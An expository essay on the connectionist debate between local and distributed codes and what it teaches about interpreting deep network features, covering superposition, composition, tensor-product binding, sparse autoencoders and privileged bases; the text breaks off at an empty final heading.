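# Localist and distributed codes: what the connectionist debate teaches about interpreting the features of deep networks

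## Local codes, distributed codes and the units of a network

A neural network can represent things with a local code or a distributed code. In a local code, each thing has its own computing element. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many elements, and the patterns for different things share elements. From the 1980s on, connectionists (psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with networks of simple elements) argued over which code such networks should use and which one training produces. Researchers trying to understand the inner workings of today's deep networks, which have many layers and far more elements, face much the same question.

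### A layer of three units

A network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight set in training, and adds the results. The unit usually passes this sum through a threshold or similar function, and its output is a single number, called its activation. Units at the same stage of processing form a layer.

A network that sorts crockery might have a layer of three units. Unit 1 is active for things people drink from, unit 2 for things that match the dinner service, and unit 3 for things that stand on the table without a saucer. A cup from the service produces the activations (1, 1, 0), a mug from outside the service produces (1, 0, 1), and a plate from the service produces (0, 1, 1). Each of these lists is an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The space has three axes in this example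 and thousands for a layer of a large language model.

A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the units. We read an activation vector along a direction by multiplying each activation by that unit's share in the mixture and adding up the results. The mixture (1, 0, 0) returns the activation of unit 1, so every unit is also a direction. Reading along the direction (½, ½, −½) gives 1 for the cup and 0 for both the mug and the plate, so this direction picks out the cup, which no single unit in the layer does.

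### Local or distributed with respect to what

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that both sides still quote. A code is local if it uses one computing element for each entity. It is distributed if each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities. Both conditions are necessary. Fifty copies of a unit that responds only to cups would use many elements to represent a cup but share none of them with other entities, and most localists would call that code local.

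*Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (Hinton, 1988) starts from a local code and reaches a distributed one by having objects share more and more units. A cup and a mug look alike and support similar predictions, so a network could attach most of what it stores about them to one unit that is active for either. If this sharing continues, eventually no object has a unit to itself.

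The crockery layer is distributed in this sense with respect to cups, mugs and plates, but local with respect to the three properties (for drinking, matching, no saucer), because each property has its own unit. The units are the same in both cases, so "distributed" describes a relation between two kinds of description. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, defines it as a many-to-many relationship, for instance between concepts and neurons, and compares the word to "moving", since an object can move only relative to something else.

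Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* illustrates the point with a well-known model of reading from 1981. The model's bottom layer has units for pen strokes, its middle layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and its top layer has a unit for each word. People usually call the model localist, but its middle layer is local for letters and distributed for words. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also responds to every other word with the same letter in the same position.

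Whether a code is local or distributed also depends on the scale. Hinton and his co-authors saw no conflict between distributed codes and the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs, because representations could be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures could occupy separate modules, while two mental images would be alternative patterns over the units of one module.

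Even with the set of things fixed, activity alone can leave it unclear whether a code is local or distributed. In the reading model, the input "blur" strongly activates its own word unit and partly activates the one for "blue", so a local code also activates several units at once. Hinton and colleagues conceded that it is hard to distinguish clearly between a local code whose activation spreads to similar items and a distributed one. Plaut and McClelland's answer is to ask separately where the knowledge, meaning the connection weights, is located. Deleting the unit for "time" from the reading model removes that word from the model. The 1986 chapter describes a small network that had learned to map 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary meanings through 20 shared intermediate units. Removing one of these units typically made several words slightly less reliable but eliminated none of them. In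 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

### Sparse codes and selective units

The terms "sparse" and "selective" are easy to confuse. A code is sparse if few of its units are active on any one input. A unit is selective if it responds to few kinds of input. The table shows two invented codes of eight units each, with 1 for an active unit.

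| | cat | violin | lorry | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First code** | | | | |
| unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| units 5 to 8 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *active units* | *2 of 8* | *2 of 8* | *2 of 8* | *2 of 8* |
| **Second code** | | | | |
| units 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unit 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| unit 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
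| unit 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *active units* | *5 of 8* | *1 of 8* | *1 of 8* | *1 of 8* |

The columns show sparseness and the rows show selectivity. The first code is sparse for such a small example, but every unit that is ever active responds to half of the inputs. In the second code, each unit responds to only one input, but a cat activates most of the layer. Both codes have eight active entries out of thirty-two, so an average over the whole table would not distinguish them.

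Plaut and McClelland also consider how closely related the things that activate a unit are, which the table leaves out. A unit that responds to cats, lions and tigers is not very selective, but what it responds to is easy to describe. They call a response "multiplex" when its causes appear unrelated, as with a unit that responds to cats and roses, and they point out that a sparse code can be highly multiplex. Recordings from people suggest that the brain uses such codes. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that a familiar stimulus activates about two in every thousand biological neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. Although this is very sparse, the region has around a billion neurons, so about two million of them take part in the pattern for each object, and the same analysis estimates that each one responds to between 50 and 150 objects.

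### Who stood where

The parallel distributed processing (PDP) group, which included Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, argued for distributed codes mostly by pointing to the benefits of sharing units between concepts. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the units active for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas uses many of the same units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions goes up as well. With one unit per animal, the network would need an extra process to extend the new fact to gorillas. A network with a distributed code can also add a new concept without having to find a spare unit that happens to have the right connections.

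The localist camp was less extreme than its name suggests. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both the scheme of one neuron per concept and the "holographic" scheme in which every unit helps to encode every concept. He was not persuaded by the common argument that local codes fail when neurons die, since three or five copies of each unit would make the loss of a concept very unlikely. He worried more about the number of things to represent, because a strictly local code might need a separate unit for one's grandmother at each age and in each outfit. He settled on a compact code nearer the local end. He also complained that people used "distributed representation" for everything from a hologram to two units that jointly code a concept, and that the term was no longer useful.

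Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, a self-described localist manifesto, asked that a model include local codes and accepted distributed ones alongside them. His test is whether each familiar item of the kind under study, such as each known word, has at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. On the PDP side, Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach was ever committed to dense patterns or to unreadable units. They say the density of activity depends on training: tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce denser activity, while tasks such as recognising words or faces, where similar inputs may need quite different outputs, push towards sparser activity.

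Both camps claimed that evidence from brains supported them. Much of the argument concerned the "grandmother cell", a biological neuron that stands for one particular person or object. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture, and argues that nobody ever settled what such a cell was supposed to do. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-responsive cells in the temporal cortex of macaques. They found that the number of faces they could distinguish from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of cells they included, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

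Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion drawn from them. A cell that responds most to his great-aunt would also respond a good deal to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell therefore helps to distinguish his grandmother from the wrestler, even though it represents neither. Adding more such cells improves discrimination in the way Abbott and his co-authors found. Page simulated a face-recognition network that was local by construction and found the same pattern. His argument seems right, and it means that this improvement is not evidence for either local or distributed coding.

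"Concept cells", which researchers found by recording from patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, seemed to give localists better evidence. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes these cells as responding to different photographs of one person and also to that person's written or spoken name. But one of its examples is a cell that fires for the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren and not for Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute this to an association the patient had learned, which may well be right, but the cell still responds to two people.

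Plaut and McClelland's deepest objection, which does not depend on recordings, is that a localist has to say which things get a unit. Grandmothers are an easy case. A harder one is the piece of toast that Jeffrey Bowers, a leading localist, ate on 28 February 2009, because he recognised it despite encountering it only once. A unit for toast in general would miss distinctions between kinds of toast that sometimes matter. But if every piece had its own unit, recognising a new piece would draw on all of those units together, and the code would no longer be local. Localists can reply that they claimed units only for familiar items. But the questions of which things get units, and who decides, also arise for artificial networks.

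### From neurons to directions

Deep networks reopened the argument, partly because recording from them is easy. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, points to dozens of studies of single units, most of them by researchers who had no stake in the psychology and wanted to know how their networks worked. Some presented many images and noted which ones drove a given unit. Others started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until it drove the unit as hard as possible, which often produced a recognisable picture. Bowers takes this as a sign that deep networks, like some PDP models before them, learn local codes. The evidence calls for some caution because, by his own account, most of the recognisable pictures came from output units, and in a network trained to name objects the training labels give each output unit its category in advance.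 The hidden units are more interesting, but the studies reported fewer recognisable pictures from them.

If a network used a local code, interpreters could list what each unit stands for. Interpreters call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. They call it polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, which is a newer name for Plaut and McClelland's multiplex response. Many units are polysemantic, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. Because a list of such units is hard to interpret, interpreters turned to directions in the hope that these would be more likely to represent single features. Tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on the activation vectors of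 a larger one, learn a set of directions called a dictionary. The dictionary usually contains more directions than there are units, and each activation vector can be rebuilt from a few of them.

The crockery layer shows why reading a layer along new axes is attractive. If we read its activations along (½, ½, −½), (½, −½, ½) and (−½, ½, ½) instead of unit by unit, the cup, the mug and the plate each score 1 on a different one of the new axes and 0 on the other two. This turns the distributed code into a local one without changing any activations.

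Feldman knew this argument in 1986 and dismissed it. He wrote that the thresholds in a network break the linear algebra and that the two codes have very different computational properties. He also objected that no single change of axes works unless the concepts are independent of one another, and therefore few. In the example, a mug that does match the service, with activations (1, 1, 1), scores ½ on all three new axes, as if it were half a cup, half a mug and half a plate. It cannot have an axis of its own because three dimensions allow only three independent axes.

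A learned dictionary is meant to get around this by adding directions anyway, letting them overlap, and relying on only a few being active at once. The result may be a local code along new axes, with one element for each thing the network represents, or it may only be a description that people find easier to read.

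## Two ways of sharing units: combining features and overlapping them

In the crockery layer, the cup and the mug share a unit because people drink from both. Unrelated things can also share units, simply so that a layer can represent more of them. Connectionists called both arrangements distributed, although they differ in what information later layers can extract and in how they benefit the network.

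### Four codes for sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four codes for coloured shapes, which he called local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, and the table shows three of them in each code. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

| Code | Units | Green square | Green circle | Red square |
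|---|---|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 0000 1000 0000 0000 |
| semi-local | 8 | 1000 1000 | 1000 0100 | 0100 1000 |
| semi-distributed | 6 | 110 110 | 110 011 | 011 110 |
| highly distributed | 4 | 0011 | 1010 | 1100 |

The local code has one unit per object. The semi-local code has four colour units and four shape units, and every object turns on one of each. The semi-distributed code also has separate units for colour and shape, but only three for each. Green turns on units A and B, red turns on B and C, blue turns on A and C, and black turns on all three. Units D, E and F represent square, circle, triangle and cross in the same way. The patterns for green and square follow *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The other patterns are one way of completing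 the scheme.

The highly distributed code gives each object an arbitrary pattern over four units. Four units have exactly sixteen patterns, so one object has to make do with silence. This is one possible assignment:

| | square | circle | triangle | cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0011 | 1010 | 0110 | 1111 |
| red | 1100 | 0101 | 1001 | 0000 |
| blue | 0001 | 1101 | 0100 | 0111 |
| black | 1110 | 0010 | 1011 | 1000 |

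The rest of the network can use only what later units can detect in the layer. A linear readout projects the layer's activations onto one direction and fires if the result passes a threshold. The codes differ a good deal in what such a readout can detect.

| Code | "Green" | "Green square" | "Green square or red circle", nothing else | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local | yes | yes | yes | clear |
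| semi-local | yes | yes | no | unclear which colour goes with which shape |
| semi-distributed | yes | yes | no | the colours can blend as well |
| highly distributed | no | yes | no | the blend can look like a different object |

The local code is wasteful, but a readout can select any set of objects from it by giving weight to their units. For example, it can find green objects by adding up their four units. Olah takes this as a warning for researchers who use linear probes, which are readouts fitted to a network's activations to test whether it represents some property. A probe for "green" would succeed on the local code, even though that code has no unit for green itself.

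In the semi-local code, a readout finds green squares by adding the green unit to the square unit and firing only if both are on. But a readout that sums units and applies a threshold cannot fire for both green squares and red circles while ignoring green circles and red squares. Each pair turns on the same four units once each, so the sums for the two pairs have the same total. If both wanted objects pass the threshold, at least one unwanted object must pass it too.

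In the semi-distributed code, the mixture A + B − C gives 2 for green, 1 for black and 0 for red or blue, so a threshold between 1 and 2 isolates green. The same mixture, up to scale, picked out the cup.

In the highly distributed code, a readout can still detect a single object. For example, adding units 3 and 4 and subtracting units 1 and 2 gives 2 for the green square and at most 1 for anything else. But no readout can detect the colour green. The activations for the green square and the green circle add up to (1, 0, 2, 1), as do those for the black circle and the black triangle, so a readout that fires for both of these green objects must also fire for at least one of the black ones. In this assignment, similar coincidences rule out readouts for the other three colours and all four shapes.

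Representing two objects at once is even harder. If a unit turns on whenever either object would turn it on, a green square and a red square together activate all four units, which is the pattern for a green cross. In the semi-distributed code, green and red together produce the pattern for black.

### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's codes vary in two separate ways, although their names suggest a single scale from local to distributed and the number of units falls steadily along it. The semi-local code saves units through composition, which means representing a thing by combining independent features such as "green" and "square". The highly distributed code saves units through superposition, which means representing more items than it has units. Each item is a whole coloured shape, as in the local code. The local code uses neither strategy, while the semi-distributed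 code uses both, because it combines a colour with a shape and represents four colours with three units.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier study of very small networks, had already used Thorpe's sixteen objects to separate the two senses of "distributed", and it called composition "decomposability". Before that, in *Local versus distributed* (2005), a comment on Page's localist manifesto, Spratling complained that "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly and suggested that a better taxonomy might settle some of the dispute.

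Olah supports the distinction with a counting argument. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot be larger than m, and ten units can represent at most ten features. If only one item occurs at a time, each item needs one state, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ items, which is 1,024 for ten units.

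In an intermediate case, features combine, but never more than two at a time. Ten units have 1,024 states, which is enough for the 991 possible combinations of 44 features (none, one or two present) but not for the 1,036 combinations of 45. Composition and superposition can therefore coexist when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the number of features. A later layer may not be able to tell the states apart, and Olah points out that retrieving items from superposition takes a non-linear step, such as a threshold.

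You cannot tell which strategy a code uses from the number of units alone. Four units could also represent the sixteen objects with two units for colour and two for shape, so that green was 10, red 01, blue 11 and black 00. A readout could then isolate green by subtracting the second unit from the first. Such a readout cannot isolate green in the scrambled table, because the patterns there were assigned without regard to colour. Olah also mentions codes that look distributed only because their features are rotated away from the axes of the units, but sets them aside as trivial.

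### What the apes share

The distinction matters for the PDP group's main argument, that distributed codes generalize, as when a fact about chimpanzees and onions carries over to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues added that the network needs more than similar patterns to respond sensibly to further facts about apes. One part of the pattern has to be identical for all apes, and the rest has to distinguish one ape from another.

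A small calculation shows why. Suppose each ape turns on a shared "ape" unit and one unit of its own, and the network predicts whether an animal likes onions by adding the weights from its active units. All weights start at zero, and each correction is split equally among the active units. Training the network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions (a target of 1) puts ½ on the ape unit and ½ on the chimpanzee unit, so the prediction for gorillas rises to ½. The network is then told that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions (a target of 0). If it is trained on the three facts repeatedly until it fits them all, the weight on the ape unit settles at ¼ and the weight on the chimpanzee unit at ¾. The prediction for gorillas drops to ¼, and the prediction for chimpanzees now comes mostly from their own unit. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions too, the weight on the ape unit and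 the prediction for gorillas would both have settled at ¾.

The chapter predicts the same pattern of rises and falls. Composition produces this pattern, because the network represents a chimpanzee as an ape with some further properties and can attach the new fact either to "ape" or to those properties. When the same learning rule is applied to Thorpe's semi-local code, learning something about green squares puts a weight of ½ on "green" and ½ on "square". Green circles and red squares then get an expectation of ½, and blue crosses get 0, which is reasonable.

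In the highly distributed code, the same lesson puts ½ on unit 3 and ½ on unit 4. A blue cross has both of these units on, so the network applies the fact to blue crosses at full strength, although they have neither the colour nor the shape of a green square. It does not apply the fact to red squares, which have neither unit on. The units are shared as much as before, but here the sharing spreads facts to the wrong objects. Hinton and colleagues wrote that when a network only has to remember unrelated items, the effects of generalization are harmful and are called interference. They also advised against choosing a random pattern for a new concept.

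In coarse coding, each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a large circular zone of the plane, and many zones overlap at every point. Neighbouring positions turn on mostly the same units, so whatever the network learns about one position carries over to those around it. The network can distinguish far more positions than it has units and still generalize well, at least if the right response to a position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Overlap can therefore help when the things that share units are alike. Composition meets this condition by giving things with a common property a common part in their codes. Codes that assign unrelated items to the same units do not meet it, so the PDP argument from generalization supports only some of the codes that people call distributed.

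### Which colour goes with which shape

Combining features has its own drawback, the binding problem, which already appeared when the semi-local code had to represent two objects. A green square and a red circle turn on the same units (green, red, square and circle) as a green circle and a red square, so the code can't distinguish the two pairs.

Hinton and colleagues used dots in a plane to show how combining features can create ambiguity. One group of units codes horizontal position and another codes vertical position. A single dot turns on one unit in each group. Two dots turn on two in each, and the same units are active whether the dots are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) or at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). A conventional computer avoids this ambiguity by storing each dot's coordinates together in a separate record.

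The problem also arises with only one dot at a time. No set of weights from the X and Y groups can make the network respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). The semi-local readout could not select green squares and red circles for the same reason.

One remedy is to add conjunctive units, each of which responds to a combination of values, such as x₁ together with y₁. If every combination gets a unit, the result is a local code for positions, and both forms of the problem disappear. But this code needs many more units. Distinguishing 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions takes 200 units with separate groups and 10,000 with a unit for each combination. With six properties of ten values each, the number rises from 60 to a million. Most of these units would also be off nearly all the time. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while a unit that is on once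 in 10,000 occasions conveys about 0.0015 bits.

A network does not always need a unit for every combination. The chapter describes a tiny language whose strings consist of "w" or "l", then "i" or "e", then "g" or "f". Only "wig" and "leg" are words. Units for single letters cannot separate words from non-words, because "w" and "l" each begin one word and one non-word ending in "g". Adding two conjunctive units, one for "wi" and one for "le", solves the problem when they are used together with the unit for a final "g". Hinton and colleagues admitted that it is hard to know in advance which combinations a task needs, and hoped that learning would find them.

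### Binding by multiplication

To represent structured things such as sentences, the 1986 chapter proposed combining each part with the role it plays. The network would turn "chimpanzee" and "the one who likes" into a single new pattern, do the same for "onion" and "the thing liked", and add the two patterns together. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) made this idea precise. The part, called a filler, has a pattern over one group of units, and the role has a pattern over another. A third group represents the binding of the two. It has one unit for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and that unit's activation is the product of the pair's activations. The pattern for a whole structure is the sum of the patterns for its bindings.

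Take colours as fillers and shapes as roles, with two units for each. Let green be (2, 1), red (1, 2), square (1, 1) and circle (1, −1). There are four binding units:

| Binding unit | Green square | Red circle | Green square with red circle | Green circle with red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour 1 × shape 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| colour 1 × shape 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| colour 2 × shape 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
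| colour 2 × shape 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ, so the code distinguishes the pairings even though every unit helps represent every object. To find the colour of the square, we multiply the activations by the pattern for "square" and divide by 2, the squared length of that pattern. The two units for colour 1 give (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2, and the two for colour 2 give (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / 2 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is green. The same procedure with the pattern for "circle" gives (1, 2), which is red.

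The scheme covers many older codes as special cases. If each colour and each shape has its own unit, the binding units are conjunctive units, and the code is Thorpe's local code. If only the roles have their own units, each role gets a separate block of units for its filler, as *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) points out. Role patterns that spread over many units mix the fillers in every unit.

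Binding with tensor products generally saves no units over a local code if the features must be recovered exactly. Exact recovery generally requires linearly independent patterns, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and n such patterns need at least n units. Four colours and four shapes would then take 4 × 4 = 16 binding units, as many as the local code has. A network can use fewer only by letting the patterns overlap and accepting some error.

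Tensor products do not remove the ambiguity completely either. A two-letter string is a sum of two bindings, one for each position. If the network holds the strings "ax" and "by" at once, the total is the same as for "bx" and "ay", however it codes the bindings. Smolensky noted that no choice of patterns can make these four strings linearly independent. The scheme binds letters to positions, but another mechanism is needed to bind the letters of one string to each other.

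Smolensky developed the scheme in reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can represent some contents can also represent their recombinations. They explained this by saying that complex representations literally contain the representations of their parts, as a written sentence contains its words. A network can recover the parts from a tensor product even though the tensor product does not contain them in that sense. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts of this kind do not explain why minds are systematic.

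*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) formalizes part of this dispute using a task in which a system must be able to set any of several properties while preserving the others, and report any of them later. Any system that does this perfectly is systematic with respect to those properties, whatever its architecture, and no behavioural test of this kind can rule out a distributed code. This supports Smolensky's claim that distributed codes can be systematic, but leaves open Fodor and McLaughlin's question of why a system would have this ability.

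### How binding can mislead a reader of feature lists

Interpretability researchers usually describe an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, one for each property present. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn that such a sum is an unordered collection. Adding a direction for "duck" to one for "capybara" gives the same vector whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. If networks represent relations, they must use another mechanism as well, and that mechanism could confuse anyone who reads a dictionary of features as a plain list of what the network represents.

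One simple way to represent an ordered pair of vectors x and y is to transform y with a fixed matrix A before adding it to x, which gives x + Ay. The matrix maps each feature direction v to a new direction Av, so a dictionary trained on these sums would tend to find each feature twice, once as v and once as Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A dictionary for 1,000 underlying features would have 2,000 entries, and the list would not show that they come in pairs.

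Such echoes could also mislead attempts to change a network's behaviour. Suppose a layer of a language model adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current word in this way. Toxicity then has one direction when the current word is toxic and another, the echo, when the previous word was. A probe trained only on the last word of each prompt might find the echo and predict toxic output well. But subtracting the echo might do little to prevent toxic output if the model relies more on the direction for the current word.

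If a network binds two vectors by multiplying them and then compresses the product into a smaller layer, 1,000 features can produce a million directions, one for each ordered pair. A dictionary might then contain many narrow versions of a feature but not the general one, and it might miss rare combinations entirely. An earlier study of a small language model found one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, though feature splitting has other possible explanations.

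The hardest mechanism to spot would be a label shared by words that belong together. These words might carry similar vectors in some part of the activation space, while words that do not belong together carry different ones. The label would only mark the match and could change from one text to the next, so a method that searches for recurring, meaningful directions might miss it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work that suggests some language models bind entities in roughly this way. They call their arguments conjectural, and the evidence they report on tensor products was mixed. One study found signs of them in recurrent networks, but another found little sign of them in CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

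### Looking for binding in trained networks

More direct evidence comes from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), which proposes that tensor products underlie what several interpretability methods find, including linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Zhang and McCoy derived a version of each method from tensor products and applied these versions to models ranging from toy networks to large language models. The derived versions performed about as well as the standard ones. Tensor products could therefore explain why the methods work, but other explanations are possible, and the result doesn't show that the models actually multiply fillers by roles.

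Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep an activation vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. Their test images resemble Thorpe's objects on a larger scale. Each image contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. They asked how much a readout could recover about which coloured shapes were present, beyond what followed from knowing the colours and the shapes. Each test image contained about 33 bits of this additional information.

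In the summary vector of DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision model, a linear readout recovered 0.8% of this binding information. A quadratic readout, which can also multiply pairs of activations, recovered 37.9%, and a four-layer network recovered 42.4%. The contrast is real, but 0.8% understates the linear readout a little. To make the three results comparable, Huang and colleagues subtracted the same amount of colour and shape information from each, the amount that a quadratic readout finds. If we instead subtract the amount that a linear readout finds, their numbers give about 9% for the linear readout.

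Huang and colleagues built a version of the quadratic readout in which all objects of one colour share a set of weights and all objects of one shape share another, and it did only slightly worse. This version extracts a colour part and a shape part from the summary vector and measures how well they match. In a tensor product, colour and shape are already multiplied together, so a linear readout should be enough. The summary vector therefore seems closer to matching labels than to Smolensky's scheme, although Huang and colleagues did not test specifically for labels. Either way, an interpreter who listed the directions active in this vector would learn a good deal about which colours and shapes were in the image but very little about which colour went with which shape.

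The patch vectors gave a very different result. A readout that could attend selectively to patches recovered 94.1% of the binding information, and when an object was present, the readout nearly always gave the most weight to the patch containing it. Different objects mostly occupy different patches, like separate records in a conventional computer, so the model does not need a special code for binding here. These measurements show what a readout can extract but, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, not whether the model itself uses the information.

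In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested the list view of sparse autoencoders in language models. If latents combine as simply as "green" and "square" do in the semi-local code, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They confirmed that sufficiently wide autoencoders behave this way on artificial data built from known features. They then took 200 nouns, placed up to five adjectives in front of each, and compared the latents active at the noun with and without the adjectives.

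Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them. The trend was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the middle layers of the most closely studied model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Most of that 60% had fallen to around zero at the noun, and few had become strongly negative, so the adjective had seldom pushed the activation vector firmly against them. Lost latents that had never been active earlier followed no such simple pattern.

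Some of this loss may occur because an adjective also changes the noun's position and the word before it. Latents that track either would switch off regardless of the adjective's meaning. Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations, interference between overlapping latents and the replacement of general latents by more specific ones, and judged that neither accounts for the whole effect. The result is a problem for anyone who treats the set of active latents as a list of an object's properties. It is less clear evidence about the language models themselves, which might combine "yellow" and "shovel" systematically but in a form that the autoencoder fails to separate.

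## Which directions count: neurons and privileged bases

A code can look distributed merely because its features lie at an angle to the units' axes. Olah set this case aside as trivial, and in theory it is, since rotating the axes restores a local code. But in a trained network, nobody knows in advance which rotation is needed, or whether the units' own axes were already the right ones. Whether a code counts as local depends on this choice, because a local code has one element per thing and the axes determine what the elements are.

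### Polysemantic units without superposition

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two features, "green" and "square", in a layer of two units. At first each feature has its own unit, so green is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1). If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, green becomes (0.71, 0.71) and square becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both features, and anyone recording from it would call it polysemantic. But the layer has lost no information, because reading along (0.71, 0.71) still gives 1 for green and 0 for square.

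Superposition also makes units polysemantic, but rotating the axes does not remove it. If three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, reading along one of them returns −½ whenever one of the others is active. Rotating the axes changes the activations but not these overlaps. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition of superposition based on the overlaps between feature directions rather than on what single units respond to.

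A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition, because the layer's features may only be rotated relative to its neurons. In that case, a better set of axes can separate the features, with no more axes than the layer has units. Under superposition, the layer represents more features than it has units, so giving each feature its own element requires a dictionary larger than the layer.

### Why a threshold fixes the axes

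Suppose a layer only adds up its weighted inputs, without a threshold. A weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into the activations W₁x, and the next matrix, W₂, turns these into the output W₂W₁x. Now let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the reverse rotation, so that RᵀR changes nothing. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, the second change absorbs the first:

(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂W₁

The two networks give the same output for every input, even though one may have a unit for each feature while every unit in the other responds to several. Their behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer either set of axes. The same is true for any invertible matrix in place of R, as long as W₂ includes its inverse.

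The two networks still respond differently to damage. Deleting unit 1 from the original code for green and square removes green and leaves square intact. After the 45-degree turn, deleting unit 1 leaves (0, 0.71) for both green and square, so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Plaut and McClelland used this kind of damage to decide whether knowledge was local or distributed. In a purely linear layer, the result depends on the choice of axes, even though that choice makes no difference to how the undamaged network behaves.

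Most layers do have a threshold or something like it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, separately for each unit. For activations z = (1, −1), applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so rotating back after the ReLU does not undo the rotation.

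Later weights cannot correct for this difference. The original ReLU layer maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. If we rotate the inputs by 45° before the ReLU, they come out as (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). Any linear readout then responds one and a half times as strongly to the second as to the first, so the responses can be equal only if both are zero. We can still renumber the units, or double one unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights, but we can no longer mix units.

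Interpreters say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from others, which can lead features to line up with them. To see why this might happen, suppose the layer with the same numbers should pass on positive values of each feature and drop negative ones. With one unit per feature, the ReLU does this and turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the turned layer, the ReLU receives (1.41, 0) and leaves it unchanged, so reading along the turned feature directions still gives 1 and the unwanted −1. Features may still not line up with the axes, because the network may have more features than units or may be doing something for which a mixture works well.

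Nonlinearity also complicates the study of directions instead of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a vector in one layer can change the direction of the resulting vector in a later layer. Suppose each of two units subtracts 1 from its input before the ReLU. The input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), while the doubled input (4, 2) becomes (3, 1), which points in a different direction. If a vector's direction represents a feature and its length represents the feature's strength, then doubling the strength has partly changed the feature into a different one.

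### Smolensky's change of coordinates

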